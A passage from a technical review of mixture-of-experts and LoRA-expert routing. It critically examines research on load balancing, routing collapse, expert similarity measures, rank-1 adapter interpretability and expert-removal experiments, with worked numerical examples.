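| New random logits each time | 32.8 | 59.6 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| No experts (ordinary model) | 33.3 | 63.0 | 31.6 | 33.6 |

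HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense, and lower perplexity means better prediction. The first three models did about equally well. In shorter runs with three seeds, the first two had average validation losses of 2.711 and 2.712. Random logits removed the entire benefit of having experts. Consistently sending similar tokens to the same experts therefore matters, but it did not require a separately learned matrix.

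The rest of the network trained together with the eight numbers, so it could learn to put useful routing information in those positions. The numbers are therefore not "raw" in the sense of being untouched by routing. Mohamud and colleagues support this with plots in which the eight positions separate tokens by expert more clearly than eight other positions do. But that result is almost guaranteed, because a token's top expert is by definition the one with the largest of those eight numbers.

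The result may not carry over to LoRA mixtures, because the base model is frozen and only the adapters in earlier layers can change the hidden states to suit a fixed routing rule. A fixed random router would divide tokens according to distinctions already present after pretraining, and the LoRA experts would have to adapt to the resulting groups. With a learned router, training can at least determine which of those distinctions the router uses.

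Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that router weights align with the main directions of the hidden states after training. When they shuffled or reversed the words of a text, the router's highest probability fell on average. A high probability may therefore partly reflect how ordinary the text is, and not only how well an expert suits it.

### Why balancing removes what tokens have in common

In the three-number example, every hidden state begins with 5. If the first weight in expert 1's row were 0.6 instead of 0, expert 1's logit would rise by 3 for every token. C's logits would become 2 and 1, and all three tokens would go to expert 1. A load-balancing loss penalises this imbalance. Training can correct it by returning the weight to 0 or by giving expert 2 the same weight, which raises both logits equally. Either way, the shared first number no longer affects which expert is chosen.

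Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick derive the general case for a simplified loss. They write each hidden state as h = μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and the individual parts ξ average to zero. When the logits are small, softmax is nearly linear, and with n experts it gives:

pᵢ ≈ 1/n + (sᵢ − s̄)/n

where s̄ is the token's mean logit. Averaged over all tokens, the contributions of ξ cancel, and only those of μ remain. If mᵢ is the amount that μ adds to expert i's logit, and m̄ is the mean of these amounts, the average probability of expert i is about 1/n + (mᵢ − m̄)/n. The simplified loss is the sum of squared differences between these averages and 1/n:

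L ≈ (1/n²) Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²

It reaches zero only when μ adds the same amount to every logit and so has no influence on the selection. In real training the loss is a small addition to the main objective, so the router probably reduces the influence of μ without eliminating it.

Measurements on gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a load-balancing loss, fit this prediction. The hidden states of a text's tokens become more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the routers' outputs do not, because the router weights align less with the direction those states share. Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts without an added loss, shows no such drop in alignment. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss, since Trinity-Mini was also trained with a different optimiser and its hidden states do not become more alike with depth. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight have the same architecture as each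 other, but they too differ in both optimiser and balancing method.

μ, which represents what the tokens in a batch have in common, depends on the batch. In a large mixed batch, it may reflect general features of text. In a batch of only medical questions, it also includes whatever makes them medical, and the loss pushes the router to ignore that. The next batch may have a different μ. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest this may be why models balanced over small batches can lose their differences between topics.

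Batch composition is especially important for LoRA fine-tuning, which often uses small batches. Zhuang and colleagues, for example, use a standard load-balancing loss in LD-MoLE. In LoRA-Mixer, Li, Song and colleagues attribute even routing within tasks to the ordinary loss. The geometric account could also explain this pattern if each batch held a single task, because the features shared by the tokens in a batch would then be the ones that identify the task.

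### Even load with mixed training signals

Removing shared directions lets the router respond to differences between tokens, but the load-balancing loss doesn't favour differences that would help the experts learn. *Routing in Gradient Space*, by Li, Du and colleagues, addresses this problem. The gradient for a group of training examples measures how a small change to each of an expert's weights would change the error on that group. One expert can improve on two groups at once if their gradients point in similar directions, but if they point in opposite directions, they partly cancel and the expert improves on neither group as much as it could.

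Their method, gradient-aligned routing, rewards the router for grouping examples whose gradients agree. For expert k, it adds up the gradients gₘ of the groups m, weighting each by pₘₖ, the probability with which the router assigns it to that expert. The router's training then maximises:

Σₖ |Σₘ pₘₖ gₘ|² / Σₘ pₘₖ

The numerator is large when the gradients agree. Dividing by the expert's total load prevents an expert from scoring well merely by receiving many examples. Suppose there are two experts and three gradients of length 1. The dot product of the first two gradients is 0.9, and the dot product of each with the third is 0.2. Assigning the first two to one expert and the third to the other scores (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 + 1, or 2.9. Pairing the third with either of the first two scores 2.2. The grouping with the closest agreement scores highest, even though none of the gradients conflict.

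Li, Du and colleagues measure the outcome with gradient-mass purity. For each expert, they add up the lengths of the gradients from each task. Purity is the largest share of the total that comes from a single task. An expert with totals of 6, 3 and 1 from three tasks has a purity of 0.6. Purity reflects which tasks supply an expert's training signal. This is closer to what the expert learns than a token count is, but it doesn't measure what the expert computes.

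In the main test with LoRA experts, they froze DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B and added eight experts of rank 16 to the feed-forward block of the last layer, with four active per token. They trained on five mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks, with five seeds each. The router received no task labels. These are averages over both models:

| Training objective for the router | Accuracy (%) | Variance of expert load | Purity |
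|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 75.93 | 0.0312 | 0.437 |
| With load balancing over each full update | 75.56 | 0.0103 | 0.443 |
| With load balancing over each small batch | 75.73 | 0.0085 | 0.442 |
| With gradient-aligned routing | 77.02 | 0.0154 | 0.565 |

The two load-balancing losses reduced the variance of the load by about two thirds or more but raised purity by less than 0.01, so the work was shared more equally while each expert's mixture of tasks barely changed. Gradient-aligned routing evened out the load less, but raised purity by 0.13. Its accuracy was 1.10 percentage points higher than that of training on the task loss alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 1.53), and it was higher for all ten combinations of model and mixture. In a separate test with a fully trainable RoBERTa model and LoRA experts in its classification head, the gain was 1.07 points.

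Purity depends on the relative size of each task's gradients as well as on routing. If eight tasks produced equally large gradients and the router ignored the task, each expert's purity would be 0.125. But if one task produced 44 per cent of the total gradient length, every expert could have a purity of 0.44 even if the router still ignored the task. The value of 0.437 for ordinary training is therefore hard to interpret without knowing each task's share of the total gradient length. The increase under gradient-aligned routing is more informative because the tasks are the same, although gradient sizes can also change during training.

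It is also unclear whether higher purity caused the gain in accuracy. Gradient-aligned routing rewards agreement between gradients, and some tasks may benefit from sharing an expert, so maximum purity may not be best. In the RoBERTa test, a competing method called CAGrad had higher purity but lower accuracy.

### How one expert comes to dominate a token

Balancing evens out the experts' average use over many tokens, but it doesn't determine how the router divides weight for a single token. In *ReMix*, Qiu and colleagues argue that routers for LoRA experts tend to give nearly all of a token's weight to one expert, which they call routing weight collapse. They support this with a theorem about random routers and a measurement during training.

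The theorem depends on the gap between the two highest logits. Every other expert's exponential is at most exp(−gap) times that of the top expert. With n experts, this limits the effective support size, the number of experts that carry appreciable weight for the token:

ESS ≤ (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−gap))²

With eight experts and a gap of 4, the upper limit on the support size is 1.27, so one expert has nearly all the weight. With a gap of 1, the limit is 12.8, which is uninformative because the support size can never exceed 8 with eight experts.

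The second step is that the gap between the two highest logits tends to grow with the logits' standard deviation. For a random router, this standard deviation is the standard deviation of the router's weights multiplied by the length of the hidden state. In the example described earlier, the logits' standard deviation is 32 and the gap between the two highest of eight logits averages about 18, so the second expert usually receives a negligible weight.

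However, the printed bound does not give the 84 per cent probability that Qiu and colleagues state for this example. At that probability, it limits the support size only to 7.7 out of 8, and it gives a limit of 2 at a probability of about 67 per cent. The conclusion still holds at this scale because a typical gap of 18 is much larger than the theorem requires.

The example's large initial scale matters more. Under Kaiming initialisation, which the theorem explicitly covers, the logits are much closer together, and the average gap falls to about 0.8. The theorem's limit is then above 33 at any probability, so it rules out no support size. If eight logits lie at their average positions for this spread, the support size is about 3.4, so a router that starts at this usual scale is uneven but far from collapsed.

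Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned MixLoRA on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and tracked the gate weights in the last layer. The support size started at about 4, fell to 1 by step 1,000 and did not recover. The starting value suggests that the initial weights were small and that training caused the collapse.

The curve from Qiu and colleagues shows the smallest support size of any token at each step. A single token with all its weight on one LoRA can bring it to 1, so the curve does not show that the average token reached this state. They also plot a typical set of weights, in which one LoRA has nearly all the weight and seven have almost none, and report that they often see this in deeper layers. An average support size over all tokens would show how often.

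Feedback during training could explain the fall. The gate weight multiplies an expert's output, so it also multiplies the gradient that reaches the expert. If two experts have weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the first receives a gradient 19 times as large, other things being equal. The first expert then improves faster on such tokens, so training tends to increase its weight further.

ReMix interrupts this feedback by giving all k active LoRAs the same constant weight, so the support size is always k. Because constant weights give the router no gradient, it is trained by reinforcement learning, trying different selections and becoming more likely to repeat those with lower error. With Llama 3 8B, ReMix averaged 60.8 per cent accuracy across maths, coding and science questions, compared with 57.4 for MixLoRA. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 56.2 with one active LoRA to 64.2 with four, so the additional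 LoRAs were useful. But ReMix changes both the weights and the way the router learns, so these results do not isolate the effect of collapse on accuracy. Because the gate weights are equal, a log must include the logits to show the router's preferences among the selected experts.

### Leaning on one expert without collapsing

Other measurements show a milder concentration. In *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) combined LoRA experts trained separately on mathematics, science, medicine, reading comprehension and grammar. For one comparison, they ran a LoRA-Mixer router that selects two experts per token and renormalises their weights. On GSM8K with Llama 3.2 3B, the larger weight averaged about 0.71.

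Molavi and colleagues describe an average larger weight of 0.71 as close to selecting a single expert. But the larger of two weights must lie between 0.5 and 1, so 0.71 is slightly nearer to an even split. Weights of 0.71 and 0.29 give a support size of 1.7. They also report an average entropy of 0.6245. If this is in bits and covers the two selected experts, it is well below the 0.87 bits that a 0.71 to 0.29 split would give for every token, so some tokens must rely on one expert much more than other tokens do.

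The paper's own method selects one expert per token and applies it at full strength. As with other top-1 designs, a fixed weight of 1 would leave the router without a gradient, so the method uses a straight-through estimator. It computes the output from the single chosen expert but calculates the router's gradient as if the softmax probabilities had been used. It averaged 72.1 per cent over the five tasks, compared with 70.8 for the two-expert router, so a second expert was not essential to good performance. The comparison doesn't show that the second expert had no effect in the two-expert model, because that model also continued to train its experts, while the one-expert method kept them frozen and trained an additional adapter in attention.

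Router scores are not always concentrated in models with full-size experts either. *From Score Distributions to Balance* (2025) sorts these models' score distributions into three kinds: one expert scores far above the rest, several score close together at the top, or the scores spread smoothly over many experts. Of the datasets it examines, GSM8K had the smoothest distributions. Qiu and colleagues found collapse in MixLoRA's last layer on the same dataset, so the subject matter alone cannot explain that collapse.

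As the earlier four-expert example showed, a router can concentrate each token's weight on one expert and still use all experts evenly. The load-balancing loss that Li, Ma and colleagues use in MixLoRA can therefore be at its balanced value while every token relies on a single LoRA.

For the same reason, Qiu and colleagues' description of the other LoRAs as wasted is accurate only for the token in question. The model computes a second LoRA's output for that token and gives it almost no weight, but the same LoRA may receive nearly all the weight for the next token.

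Collapse over a whole dataset is a different failure, and it does occur with LoRA experts. In a version of the RoBERTa test that sent each example to one expert, Li, Du and colleagues found that training on the task loss alone concentrated the routing on a single expert in 17 of 25 runs. With gradient-aligned routing, this happened in 1 of 25 runs.

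## Whether different LoRA experts do different things

A router can send maths to one LoRA expert and medicine to another even if both experts apply the same correction. The selection ratios would then differ clearly between the two tasks, although swapping the experts would not change any answers. Gradient-mass purity is better evidence of whether experts do different things, because it measures which task supplied an expert's training signal. But it doesn't measure what the expert adds to the layer, which depends on its matrices A and B and on the hidden states it receives.

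### A mixture as one larger adapter

A mixture of LoRA experts is mathematically a single adapter with an extra step in the middle. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Each Rank Could be an Expert*, derive this by joining the experts' matrices. Stack A₁, A₂ and so on into one tall matrix Ã, and set B₁, B₂ and so on side by side in one wide matrix B̃. Then:

Σ gᵢBᵢAᵢx = B̃ G(x) Ã x

G(x) is a diagonal matrix that multiplies every component belonging to expert i by gᵢ. Eight experts of rank 8 therefore form one adapter of rank 64. Ã reduces the hidden state to 64 numbers, the gate weights rescale these in blocks of eight, and B̃ maps the result back to full width. Top-k routing sets the blocks of the unselected experts to zero.

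If the gate weights are the same for every token, G is a constant matrix. Multiplying it into B̃ once gives an ordinary LoRA of rank 64, which can be merged into W. A mixture differs from an ordinary LoRA of the same total rank only in that its gate weights vary from token to token.

That variation matters only if the experts differ. Take two experts whose gate weights sum to 1, and write E₁ and E₂ for B₁A₁ and B₂A₂:

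g₁E₁x + g₂E₂x = ½(E₁ + E₂)x + (g₁ − ½)(E₁ − E₂)x

The term with ½(E₁ + E₂) is an ordinary LoRA that acts the same way on every token. Routing affects the output only through the other term, which multiplies the gate's departure from an even split by the difference between the experts. If E₁ equals E₂, this term is zero however sharply the router separates the tasks. Router logs contain g₁ but no information about E₁ − E₂.

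### How far an expert moves the output

An expert's contribution for one token can be defined as the length of what it adds, relative to the output of the frozen matrix:

cᵢ = |gᵢBᵢAᵢx| / |Wx|

If the implementation also multiplies the update by α/r, that factor belongs in the numerator. Suppose Wx has length 1 and the layer runs two experts:

| Expert | Gate weight | Length of BᵢAᵢx | Contribution |
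|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

Expert 2 changes the output more than twice as much as the expert with the largest gate weight, so anyone who explained this token by the largest gate weight would pick the wrong expert.

How far the two experts together move the output depends on the directions of their updates. They move it by 0.29 if the updates point the same way, by about 0.22 if they are at right angles, and by 0.11 if they point in opposite ways. Even a large contribution may not affect the answer, because later layers may make little use of its direction.

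*SOS-LoRA* (2026), whose experts have fixed scales, uses a measure that needs no text. It divides the Frobenius norm of each expert's update matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the total for all experts. This could mislead in a routed mixture because it leaves out the gate weights and the inputs. For example, an expert with large weights may mostly receive hidden states for which its output is small.

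The gate weight also changes the effect of a separately trained expert, which learned its correction at full strength. At a weight of 0.71, the expert supplies 71 per cent of that correction, and another expert's update makes up the rest. The one-expert method of Molavi and colleagues avoids this.

### What the distance between experts measures

MoLA, which gives different layers different numbers of experts, is an early case in which the router used the experts evenly and the experts were similar. In *Higher Layers Need More LoRA Experts*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained it on 50,000 instructions, using Llama 2 7B as the base model. Each expert had rank 8, and two were active per token. The router selected most experts often and a few seldom. Most experts had an average gate weight of about 0.5, but this is weak evidence that they were equally important. The two renormalised weights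 for each token always average 0.5, and an expert whose weight alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average as one whose weight is always 0.5.

Gao and colleagues measured the Frobenius norm of the difference between pairs of experts' weight matrices in the attention modules. This distance grew from lower to higher layers in every configuration. They conclude that experts in lower layers are more redundant.

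But this distance depends on the size of the weights as well as on how the experts differ. For two matrices P and Q:

‖P − Q‖² = ‖P‖² + ‖Q‖² − 2⟨P, Q⟩

Here ⟨P, Q⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, which is 0 when the matrices are at right angles. Two such matrices of size 1 are 1.41 apart. Tripling both increases the distance to 4.24, although they are still at right angles. The curve would therefore rise in the same way if fine-tuning only made larger corrections in higher layers. Dividing by the sizes of the matrices would remove this effect.

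The accuracy results only partly support the idea that experts in the lower layers are redundant. Gao and colleagues kept the total number of experts fixed and compared three arrangements: 2, 4, 6 and 8 experts per layer in successive quarters of the model from bottom to top, the reverse, and 5 in every layer. After instruction tuning, average accuracy over six tests was 84.8% with most experts at the top, 84.2% with most at the bottom and 83.9% with an even spread. If extra experts in the lower layers were useless, putting most experts there should have scored below the even spread, not above it. However, the differences are small, and one of the tests has only 277 questions.

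The measured difference between two experts also depends on which matrices one compares. Many pairs of factors A and B give the same product BA. For example, doubling A and halving B leaves it unchanged. *CoRe-MoE* (2026) therefore compares the subspaces that the factors span instead of their raw entries. Gao and colleagues do not specify whether they measure distance between the factors or between the products.

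Even in a sound comparison, A matrices can look alike because they started from the same random values. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *HydraLoRA*, found that LoRAs trained on different tasks had nearly the same A matrices but distinct B matrices. They suggested that A captures what the tasks have in common, and built HydraLoRA around a single shared A. When Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, repeated the comparison on Llama 2 7B with different random seeds, the similarity between A matrices largely disappeared, even for two LoRAs trained on the same task. A had barely moved from its starting values, so similar A matrices mostly indicated a shared seed. The B matrices were more alike across seeds than the A matrices were.

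A more direct approach gives every expert the same inputs and compares the outputs. *ACE* (2026) does this for LoRA adapters that are attached to OLMoE's full-size experts and fine-tuned on a commonsense test. In the layers it plots, some groups of adapters have very similar outputs, while other adapters remain distinct. It measures similarity with CKA, which compares how two adapters arrange the same set of inputs relative to one another. Rotating all of one adapter's outputs doesn't change the score, so two adapters could get the maximum score of 1 and still push the hidden state in different directions. Measuring the angle between their updates for each token would detect this.

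Full-size experts also overlap, though they are far from copies of one another. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) estimates that the number of independent directions covered by the experts' outputs is at most 63 to 65 per cent of the number of experts, or about 41 directions for 64 experts.

### Similar heads, with and without a router

In *R-LoRA*, Liu, Chang and Wu (2025) trained HydraLoRA on five tasks with Qwen2.5-3B. They found an average cosine similarity of about 80 per cent between its heads (the separate B matrices), which they attribute to the start of training. All heads begin at zero and receive the same vector Ax, so for a given token their first updates differ only by the gate weights. A new router's weights may not differ enough to separate the heads. He and colleagues say more generally that experts converge on similar features if the router develops no strong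 preferences.

R-LoRA gives each head random starting values and its own dropout, which randomly switches off part of the head's input during training. Similarity between heads fell below 70 per cent. Some of that fall may be left over from the random starting values, as with the A matrices, rather than reflecting different knowledge. On a smaller model, average accuracy rose from 72.69 for HydraLoRA to 73.02 with dropout alone, 72.98 with random starting values alone and 73.59 with both.

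The same three researchers later questioned whether the heads need to differ. In *From Isolation to Alignment* (Liu, Chang and Wu, 2025), they removed R-LoRA's router and simply summed the heads. In this model, M-LoRA, the median similarity between heads was above 0.85, yet it had the highest average over five tasks. They also trained versions without dropout:

| Average accuracy | With router | Without router |
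|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 74.67 (R-LoRA) | 75.45 (M-LoRA) |
| Without dropout | 74.04 (HydraLoRA) | 73.82 |

Another table in the paper gives 73.58 for HydraLoRA without its router. On either figure, removing the router lowered HydraLoRA's accuracy by less than half a point. With dropout, removing the router raised accuracy by 0.78 points. Dropout helped more without a router (1.63 points) than with one (0.63 points). Liu and colleagues conclude that dropout makes the heads work as an ensemble and is the main reason for M-LoRA's advantage. But the comparison between HydraLoRA and R-LoRA also includes the effect of the random starting values, so the table does not fully isolate dropout.

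The one-adapter derivation makes the result less paradoxical. Because M-LoRA's heads share A and have no token-dependent weights, their sum is:

B₁Ax + B₂Ax + … = (B₁ + B₂ + …)Ax

Dropout is off after training, so the finished model contains one ordinary LoRA with the rank of a single head. Its heads cannot specialise in different tokens, however much they differ. Any advantage over a LoRA of that rank must come from how the extra heads and dropout affected training.

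These results show that the models could learn the five tasks about as well without a router. They do not show that HydraLoRA's trained router has no effect, because the versions without a router could adapt to its absence throughout training. A cosine of 0.80 also does not mean that routing is irrelevant. Two heads of equal length with that cosine differ by a vector about 63 per cent as long as either head, so they can still make different corrections.

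### Several experts or one adapter of equal size

If experts learn usefully different things, a routed mixture should beat a single LoRA with about as many trainable parameters. The published comparisons disagree:

| Comparison | Single LoRA | Several experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, MMLU | 46.59 | 46.82 to 46.94 |
| Gao and colleagues, six tests after instruction tuning | 82.7 | 84.2 |
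| Liu and colleagues, eight trained tasks, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.48 | 76.80 (HydraLoRA), 77.99 (R-LoRA) |
| Liu and colleagues, unseen reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.36 | 47.38 (HydraLoRA), 48.32 (R-LoRA) |
| Zhao and colleagues, 48 trained tasks, Llama 2 7B | 57.8 | 53.3 to 56.1 |

Tian and colleagues split a LoRA of rank 32 into two, four or eight smaller ones and took the gain as a sign that tasks interfere with one another in a single adapter. The gain is at most 0.35 points, and one score on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so this result alone is weak evidence. The split into four also scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher on medicine, law, code and maths. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, eight experts of rank 8 per layer scored 1.5 points higher on average than a LoRA of rank 64. Zhao and colleagues compared the same two sizes and found that the single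 LoRA scored higher than top-1, top-2 and soft mixtures.

"Equal size" can refer to all the parameters or only to those that act on a given token. A LoRA of rank 64 uses all 64 components for every token, whereas a top-2 mixture of rank-8 experts uses 16. The mixtures look better when the number of active parameters is equal. Zhao and colleagues' LoRA of rank 8 averaged 52.9, below their top-1 mixture of rank-8 experts.

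The scale of the updates might explain why their soft mixture also lost to the single LoRA. The number of active components cannot, because the soft mixture uses all 64. In the formula with G(x), an ordinary LoRA has a weight of 1 on every block, while eight soft gate weights average ⅛. With the same matrices, learning rate and α, the mixture therefore starts with much smaller updates. Gao and colleagues' settings may have had the opposite effect. They set α to 16, which multiplies each rank-8 expert's update by 2. If the rank-64 LoRA had the same α, its update was multiplied by 0.25.

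Tuning the learning rate can remove gaps of this size. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants across wide ranges of learning rates. The best rate differed up to tenfold between methods, but at their best rates all ten performed within 1 to 2 per cent of one another. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 64 earlier LoRA studies they surveyed had tuned the learning rate. None of the nine variants was a routed mixture, so the finding does not show whether experts help, but it makes a one-point lead at a single learning rate hard to interpret.

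The results may also depend on whether the test tasks were seen in training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, routed models beat a single LoRA on the tasks they had trained on, but mostly lost or tied on unseen ones. This would happen if the experts had learned the quirks of each training task. The pattern is not general, though, because Zhao and colleagues' mixtures lost on trained tasks.

Repeated runs would show which gaps are real. Liu and colleagues report 77.99 for R-LoRA on the eight tasks in the main comparison, but 79.01 ± 0.24 over three runs with supposedly identical settings. R-LoRA trails M-LoRA by less than this difference in either comparison.

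A convincing test would match both total and active rank, tune the learning rate and scale separately for each model, repeat training with several seeds, and evaluate on both trained and unseen tasks. It would also separate the effect of the experts from the effect of the router. *Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which every routing method first uses the same pool of trained experts and has an equal tuning budget. In a separate comparison, each method trains its own experts, so a higher score could come from better experts or better routing.

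### Reading the adapter instead of the router

The adapter itself is easier to interpret when its experts have rank 1. A is then a single row a, and B is a single column b, so the expert adds g(a·x)b. This update always lies along the same line, and a·x determines its size and which way it points.

Zhao and colleagues' design, SMoRA, splits a LoRA of rank 64 into 64 rank-one experts, of which the router selects eight. It averaged 58.8 on the 48 tasks, one point above the ordinary LoRA of rank 64. In a separate series with 64 total ranks and 16 active, dividing the ranks into smaller experts gave higher accuracy and made the experts' parameters less similar. Tasks from the same family also had similar routing. But a rank with a high gate weight adds almost nothing when a·x is close to zero, so these routing plots still have to be read alongside the contribution measure.

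*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) removes the separate router. It computes Ax, sets negative values to zero and keeps the k largest. A component is selected because its own activation is high, so selection is closely tied to what the component adds, although that also depends on the length of its column in B.

In an ordinary LoRA, any invertible matrix M can mix the components without changing the result, because BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA). Component 3 of an ordinary rank-16 adapter therefore has no unique meaning. Selecting individual components also gives them a fixed identity, because mixing them would then generally change the result. A rank-1 adapter avoids the problem even without selection, since M is a single number and can change only the scale and sign.

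Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used this property to study a model without a router. They added a rank-1 LoRA to each of seven matrices in all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained these LoRAs on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. On three benchmarks, this recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning. On one of them, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 23 to 50 per cent, while full fine-tuning raised it to 60 per cent.

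The adapter gives 448 activations per token, one from each component. A language model read the 64 passages that activated each component most strongly and described what they had in common. One component responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in molecules. The language model judged 22 per cent of the components to have a single clear meaning, about the same as for neurons in the base model. Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 activations together. Of its roughly 2,000 features, 62 per cent had a single clear meaning. Much of the readable information therefore lay in combinations of components.

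Training the autoencoder on the adapter's own activations was probably important. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that autoencoders trained on a base model reconstructed the adapter's additions poorly. An auditor who relied on base-model autoencoders could miss what fine-tuning had changed.

Ward and colleagues also removed parts of the adapter. The model still outperformed the base model without the attention components, but its performance fell sharply without the feed-forward components, dropping below the base model's on one of the three benchmarks. The feed-forward components therefore matter as a group, but this result does not confirm the meaning assigned to any one of them. Ward and colleagues also tried to steer the model along individual directions. They saw noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal activation, and the model then tended to backtrack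 with words such as "Wait".

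## What happens when the route is changed

A router log records the route a model took, but not what the model would have done on a different route. To find that out, a researcher has to change the route and run the model again. Nearly all published experiments of this kind use models with full-size experts rather than LoRA experts.

### Ways of changing a route

Take the earlier example of a layer with four experts, logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and top-2 routing with renormalised weights. A researcher could change its route in several ways:

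| Intervention | Experts that act, with gate weights |
|---|---|
| None | expert 1 (0.731), expert 2 (0.269) |
| Remove expert 1, route fixed | expert 2 (0.269) |
| Block expert 1, router chooses again | expert 2 (0.731), expert 3 (0.269) |
| Swap expert 1 for expert 4 | expert 4 (0.731), expert 2 (0.269) |
| Add 8 to expert 4's logit | expert 4 (0.993), expert 1 (0.007) |
| Shuffle the logits at random | a random pair (0.731 and 0.269) |

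Removing an expert with the route fixed leaves the other expert's weight unchanged, so the layer's output loses only the removed expert's update. But the total weight is then lower than the model was trained for, which could itself do harm. Blocking an expert avoids this because the router selects another in its place, but it changes three things at once: expert 1 is removed, expert 3 is added, and expert 2's weight nearly triples. If the answer stays the same, expert 1 may have been unimportant, or expert 3 may have had the same effect.

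A swap keeps the gate weights and changes only which expert receives them, so it is the most direct test of whether the router's choice matters. Adding a bias to a logit can bring in an expert that the router would not have selected, but it also changes the weights. In the example, a bias just above 2 is enough to select expert 4 with a weight of about 0.27, and a bias of 8 gives it almost all the weight.

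Replacing a layer's router with a random one tests all of that layer's choices together. In 2021, researchers did this in a large image classifier with full-size experts. Randomising a single layer's router reduced performance only a little at most depths, but a lot in the last two routed layers. When they randomised every router up to a given depth, performance fell quickly.

An experiment described as holding the route fixed may fix it only in the layer being tested. That layer's altered output passes to the next layer, whose router may choose differently unless the researcher fixes the later choices too.

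All these tests need controls, because almost any disturbance can make a model worse. If a researcher removes a supposed maths expert, a fair control is to remove another expert that the router selected for the same token, with a similar gate weight and an update of similar length. The researcher also has to try text without maths, since an expert whose removal harms performance on all text is not a maths specialist. Removing an expert tests whether the model needed it. To test whether the expert can produce a behaviour, the researcher can force the router to select it.

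### Do heavily used experts matter more?

Developers often shrink models with full-size experts by deleting the experts with the lowest usage statistics, assuming that these matter least. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested whether such statistics predict how much an expert matters for single tokens in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The study computed four statistics for each expert over encyclopaedia texts: its selection ratio, the average size of its output, its mean gate weight when selected, and how much its output varied.

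They tested each statistic at 200 token positions in each of five layers per model. At each position, they used the statistic to rank the experts the router had selected. Keeping the route fixed, they removed the highest-ranked expert and recorded the rise in prediction error, then did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic predicted importance, removing the highest-ranked expert would usually raise the error more.

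Their measure of the difference is Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation. For normally distributed differences, a d of 0.23 would mean that the highest-ranked expert mattered more at about 59 per cent of positions, where a useless statistic would give 50. These are the ranges of d over the five layers:

| Basis of the ranking | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
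|---|---|---|---|
| Selection ratio | −0.07 to 0.07 | −0.13 to 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
| Average output size | −0.10 to 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Mean gate weight when selected | −0.10 to 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.13 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| Variation in output | −0.10 to 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Gate weight for the token itself | −0.11 to 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.10 |

For the four usage statistics, every d was below 0.23, and none of the 60 combinations passed both significance tests that Engmann and colleagues required. They conclude that none of these statistics reliably predicts which expert's removal will hurt performance.

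This is good evidence against a strong relationship, but a weak one may exist. Each d has a margin of error of about ±0.14. Of the 60 values, 44 are positive, compared with about 30 expected by chance, including 14 of the 15 for average output size. The values are not fully independent, so these counts do not establish an effect, but they suggest that some of the statistics carry a little information that 200 positions are too few to detect.

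The last row of the table is a control that ranks the experts by their gate weight for the token under test. Engmann and colleagues accept one effect from this control, a d of 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer, but dismiss an almost identical d of 0.222 for variation in output at Qwen's last layer. The Qwen result passed their first test, but its p-value on the second was 0.036, above their threshold of 0.01. The gate-weight result also misses that threshold, with a p-value of 0.019, so by the same rule both would count as noise.

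In Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with higher gate weights tended to change the layer's output more. The rank correlation between gate weight and the size of the change, measured across the 60 experts at each tested layer, ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. However, experts that changed the output more did not reliably matter more for the next word.

One reason may be that most removals do little harm. OLMoE selects eight experts per token, and Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of them in one layer at a time, starting with those with the highest gate weights. Removing seven at layer 0, 1, 7, 8 or 9 raised the average error by at most 0.083 nats, equivalent to cutting the correct token's probability by 8 per cent. Removing seven at the last layer raised it by 0.431 nats, equivalent to a 35 per cent cut.

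A few tokens depended heavily on their experts, which the averages don't show. Even in the last layer, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats, but for the worst-affected 5 per cent of positions it was at least 2.6 nats, so the correct token lost at least 93 per cent of its probability. The test also didn't measure the effect of removing experts from many layers at once, or for every token of a text. Masking the "Standing Committee" in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite may have done so much more damage to exam answers because it removed those experts for every token.

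*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* found large effects from single experts in a language model with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 rank-1 experts in each layer. Like a rank-1 LoRA, each expert can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, but these experts replace the feed-forward block instead of running beside a frozen one. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing the top-weighted expert in one late layer cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent.

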